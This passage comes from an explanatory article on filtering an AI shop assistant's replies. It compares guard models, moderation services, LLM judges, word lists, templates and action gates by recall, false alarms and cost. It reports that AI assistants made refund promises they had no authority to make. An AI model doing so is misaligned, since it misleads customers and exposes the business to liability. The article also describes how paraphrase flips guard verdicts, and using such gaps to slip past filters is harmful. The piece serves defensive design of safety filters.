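| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68.8 | 29 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 65.5 | 62 ms |
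| Roblox Guard 1.0 | 79.9 | 244 ms |
| GuardReasoner 8B (writes out its reasoning) | 81.0 | 792 ms |
| RealGuard 8B | 82.8 | 57 ms |

A delay of 57 milliseconds is too short for a customer to notice. But these models detect general harms such as violence, not refund promises, so the shop needs a filter that can apply the shop's own rule.

*Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that does this with written policies. It picks the relevant policy from a collection the developer can edit, then checks the text against it. It was right in 93.7% of 7,033 test cases, and the delay averaged 58 milliseconds, or 240 including the choice of policy. The shop could add a policy such as "Never tell customers that we will pay them" and change it later without retraining the model.

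A large general-purpose model can also act as the judge, though it is slower. In *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* (2025), judging each output took a median of 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, while rules based on patterns and embeddings took 11 to 15 milliseconds to check each prompt. A run of 520 prompts cost $2 to $3 in fees, including writing new rules, which is roughly $5,000 per million replies. When the judge catches a violation, the system writes a new rule so that the faster filter can block similar prompts.

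In the opioid study, language models used as judges had much higher recall than word lists but lower precision. On 4,062 tweets that people had labelled, six published lists had a recall of between 5% and 39%, and four models had between 69% and 97%. The sample included every tweet that GPT-4 had marked as opioid-related but only a small fraction of those it had rejected, so GPT-4's recall in particular looks better than it was. The list with the highest recall had a precision of 90%, compared with 79% for GPT-5, the most precise model.

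Carpenter and colleagues also replaced drug slang with the names of Pokémon characters, to imitate slang that nobody has listed yet. The models still recognised an average of 59% of the opioid tweets from context alone, and 98% of the tweets they flagged were opioid tweets. A list from the US Drug Enforcement Administration caught 10%.

### When a classifier depends on words too

Classifiers learn from examples, and in many datasets certain words go with certain labels. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) investigated this with about five million queries to five commercial moderation services. The test sets from Civil Comments and the Social Bias Inference Corpus were each half hateful and half harmless. The hate in Civil Comments is mostly explicit and appears in long comments, while many posts in the Social Bias Inference Corpus only imply it.

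| Service | Explicit hate missed | Implicit hate missed | False alarms, explicit set | False alarms, implicit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 8% | 25% | 8% | 13% |
| Google Natural Language | 2% | 22% | 58% | 50% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 26% | 53% | 17% | 9% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 28% | 42% | 20% | 32% |
| Perspective | 21% | 55% | 3% | 22% |

All five missed a larger share of the implicit hate, as AutoMod did on Twitch. Google's service missed the least, but only because it blocked so much, including at least half of the harmless posts.

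Hartmann and colleagues found that the services often relied on the names of groups, such as "black", to predict hate. In one test on ToxiGen, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, although only 200 were hateful. Hateful statements can also avoid these names. One in ToxiGen ranks people's worth by the amount of melanin in their skin, without using a slur or naming a group.

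Perspective missed 75% of ToxiGen's hateful statements, partly because of the threshold used. It blocked only 1% of the harmless statements, and it scored a random hateful statement above a random harmless one 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught more hateful statements, so the shop should try several thresholds before paying for a different filter.

The services were cheap when Hartmann and colleagues tested them in 2024. At the listed prices, checking a million replies of 300 characters each would have cost $300 with Amazon, $400 with Microsoft and $1,500 with Google. The other two services were free.

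Newer guard models can also react to wording. *Guarding the Meaning* used a language model to paraphrase replies that six guard models had confidently labelled unsafe. For 36% to 75% of these replies, depending on the guard model, at least one paraphrase changed the verdict to safe. These figures are rough, because rates of exactly 50%, 60% and 75% suggest that some of the models had very few such replies. Training each guard model to give all paraphrases of a reply the same score made verdicts change 45% to 81% less often and needed no new human labels. Accuracy on a standard test also rose slightly for five of the six models. But on styles absent from the training, such as legal jargon and pirate talk, at least two of the models changed their verdicts more often than before on replies they had confidently labelled safe.

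Alarming words cause false alarms as well. In *COGNIT-Guard* (2026), an untuned classifier blocked 85 of 238 harmless questions about legal compliance, and inserting words about punishment into neutral questions made its false alarms much more common. After training on the task, it blocked only one of the 238, and its recall rose from 85% to 98%. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) found that the choice of harmless texts matters just as much. With the false alarm rate fixed at 1%, Google's ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful texts when the harmless ones were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when they were XSTest's safe questions, which merely sound dangerous. WildGuard, from the research institute AI2, caught at least 97.5% in every combination.

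### One word with opposite meanings

Slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed are a harder test, because the same word can express pride or contempt. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, collected 300 posts, each containing one of three such slurs, and had members of the affected communities label them. The labellers often disagreed, with agreement of only 0.06 to 0.21, depending on the slur, on a scale like κ's. Any "correct" label is therefore a majority opinion, and no filter could satisfy everyone.

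*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) used these posts to audit eight language models, four of them general-purpose models and four moderation systems. Their agreement with the majority label (κ) ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have been right more often than nearly every model.

WildGuard, which scored almost perfectly on XSTest, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful. Its developers built it to classify requests to a chatbot, so social media posts may have been an unfair test. Even so, a shop can't assume that a filter that scores well on one kind of text will work well on another.

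Chance and Chang then added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. This raised the F1 scores of four systems and lowered those of two. The remaining two, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3, don't take their policy from the prompt, so a developer can't correct them this way. ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, but mainly because it became more lenient towards both reclaimed and derogatory posts, so it is also more likely to miss real abuse.

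The definitions changed the models' explanations more than their decisions. The explanations were full of words from the new prompt, and "reclamatory" became one of the most typical words in explanations of why a post was derogatory. The general-purpose models in the audit, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer the strongest available, and newer ones may do better. But a shop that writes a careful definition of "promise" for its judge should still compare the judge's verdicts with human labels, because a convincing explanation is weak evidence that a verdict is correct.

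### Templates and separately checked actions

The shop can avoid much of this by giving the model less freedom on sensitive subjects. Staff could write and approve a fixed reply to refund requests, such as "Only our staff can decide on refunds. Please use this form to ask them." The software would then send that text instead of a reply written by the model. The fixed reply can't contain an unapproved promise, so it doesn't need filtering.

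The software still has to recognise which messages need the template, and customers can word a request for money in as many ways as a model can word a promise. Mistakes do less harm here, though, because a customer who gets the template unnecessarily only gets a stiff answer. A greater weakness is that a model may offer money before anyone asks for it, as models did in the simulated complaints from Ng and colleagues. Templates also make the assistant less helpful, and staff have to update them whenever the policy changes.

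Another approach lets the model write freely but allows only a separate program to issue refunds. The program requires an order number, an amount no higher than the price, and staff approval. These are fixed fields with exact values, so paraphrase is no longer a problem at this step. For AI agents that take many kinds of action, a model can review each action before it happens. *Jev-Guard* includes a separate permission gate for this, which averaged 1.33 seconds per task, compared with 4.80 seconds for a language model trained as a judge. The researchers observed no policy violations with either.

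A check on actions protects the shop's bank account, but it doesn't stop the assistant from writing "You'll have the £60 by Friday". The customer may reasonably rely on that and buy a replacement kettle, and the shop could then be liable, as Air Canada was for its chatbot's answer. A notice beside the chat saying that only a confirmation e-mail counts might make such reliance less reasonable. But an answer with an amount and a date contradicts the notice, and a tribunal could well side with the customer.

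The separate program gives the shop a record to compare with its conversations. Each night, a slow, careful judge could search the day's replies for promises, and staff could contact every customer who had received a promise but no refund. This would shorten the time in which the customer might act on the promise, though it wouldn't undo it. Tang and colleagues' method of rewriting empty promises acts sooner, but it has to check each reply before the customer sees it.

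### Where a list is the better tool

For some rules, a word list works better than any of the methods above. A password or an access key has an exact form, a staff member has one name, and a company that never wants its assistant to write a certain slur doesn't need to know whether a use is friendly. In the image-prompt test, the word list was the most accurate method when the prompt named a concept that was not in Latent Guard's training, though Latent Guard did better on named concepts that were (86.8% against 80.5%). Four of the six opioid lists were more precise than all four language models.

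Lists are also easy to run and explain. Pattern matching takes milliseconds and incurs no model fees, though *A Self-Improving Architecture for Dynamic Safety in Large Language Models* notes that the time grows in proportion to the number of patterns. The same text always gets the same result. If a list blocks a harmless reply, the developer can find the entry responsible in seconds and delete it, whereas changing a guard model's verdict may require retraining.

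A natural approach is therefore to use both, with the list blocking what it matches and a classifier checking the rest. But assuming that their misses are independent can overestimate their combined recall. If the shop's list catches 60% of promises and a classifier catches 80%, independence would mean that only 8% of promises (0.4 × 0.2) get past both, for a combined recall of 92%.

In practice, a promise without a listed word is often harder for the classifier too. Suppose it catches 95% of the promises that contain a listed word and 57.5% of those that don't. Its overall recall is still 80% (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.575), but most of its catches are promises the list would have blocked anyway. The combined recall is

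list's recall + (1 − list's recall) × classifier's recall on what the list misses,

which is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.575, or 83%. The two filters' false alarms add up as well, except where both block the same harmless reply.

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (2026) reports on two overlapping filters in a system that handles computer security alerts. A filter based on a language model caught 189 of 200 malicious inputs, with a median delay of 14 seconds. A set of patterns caught all 50 of the inputs that attackers might disguise with tricks such as look-alike letters, and it raised no false alarms. Together they caught only 190, because the language model also caught 49 of those 50. If the two filters were independent, the patterns would be expected to add about three catches instead of one, so the shortfall could be chance. The patterns still saved some time,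 since an input they block never reaches the slower filter.

The shop should therefore choose its classifier by its recall on the promises that the list misses. A classifier that catches 50% of promises with a listed word and 70% of those without has an overall recall of 58%, below the 80% of the classifier above. But combined with the list, it catches 88% of promises.
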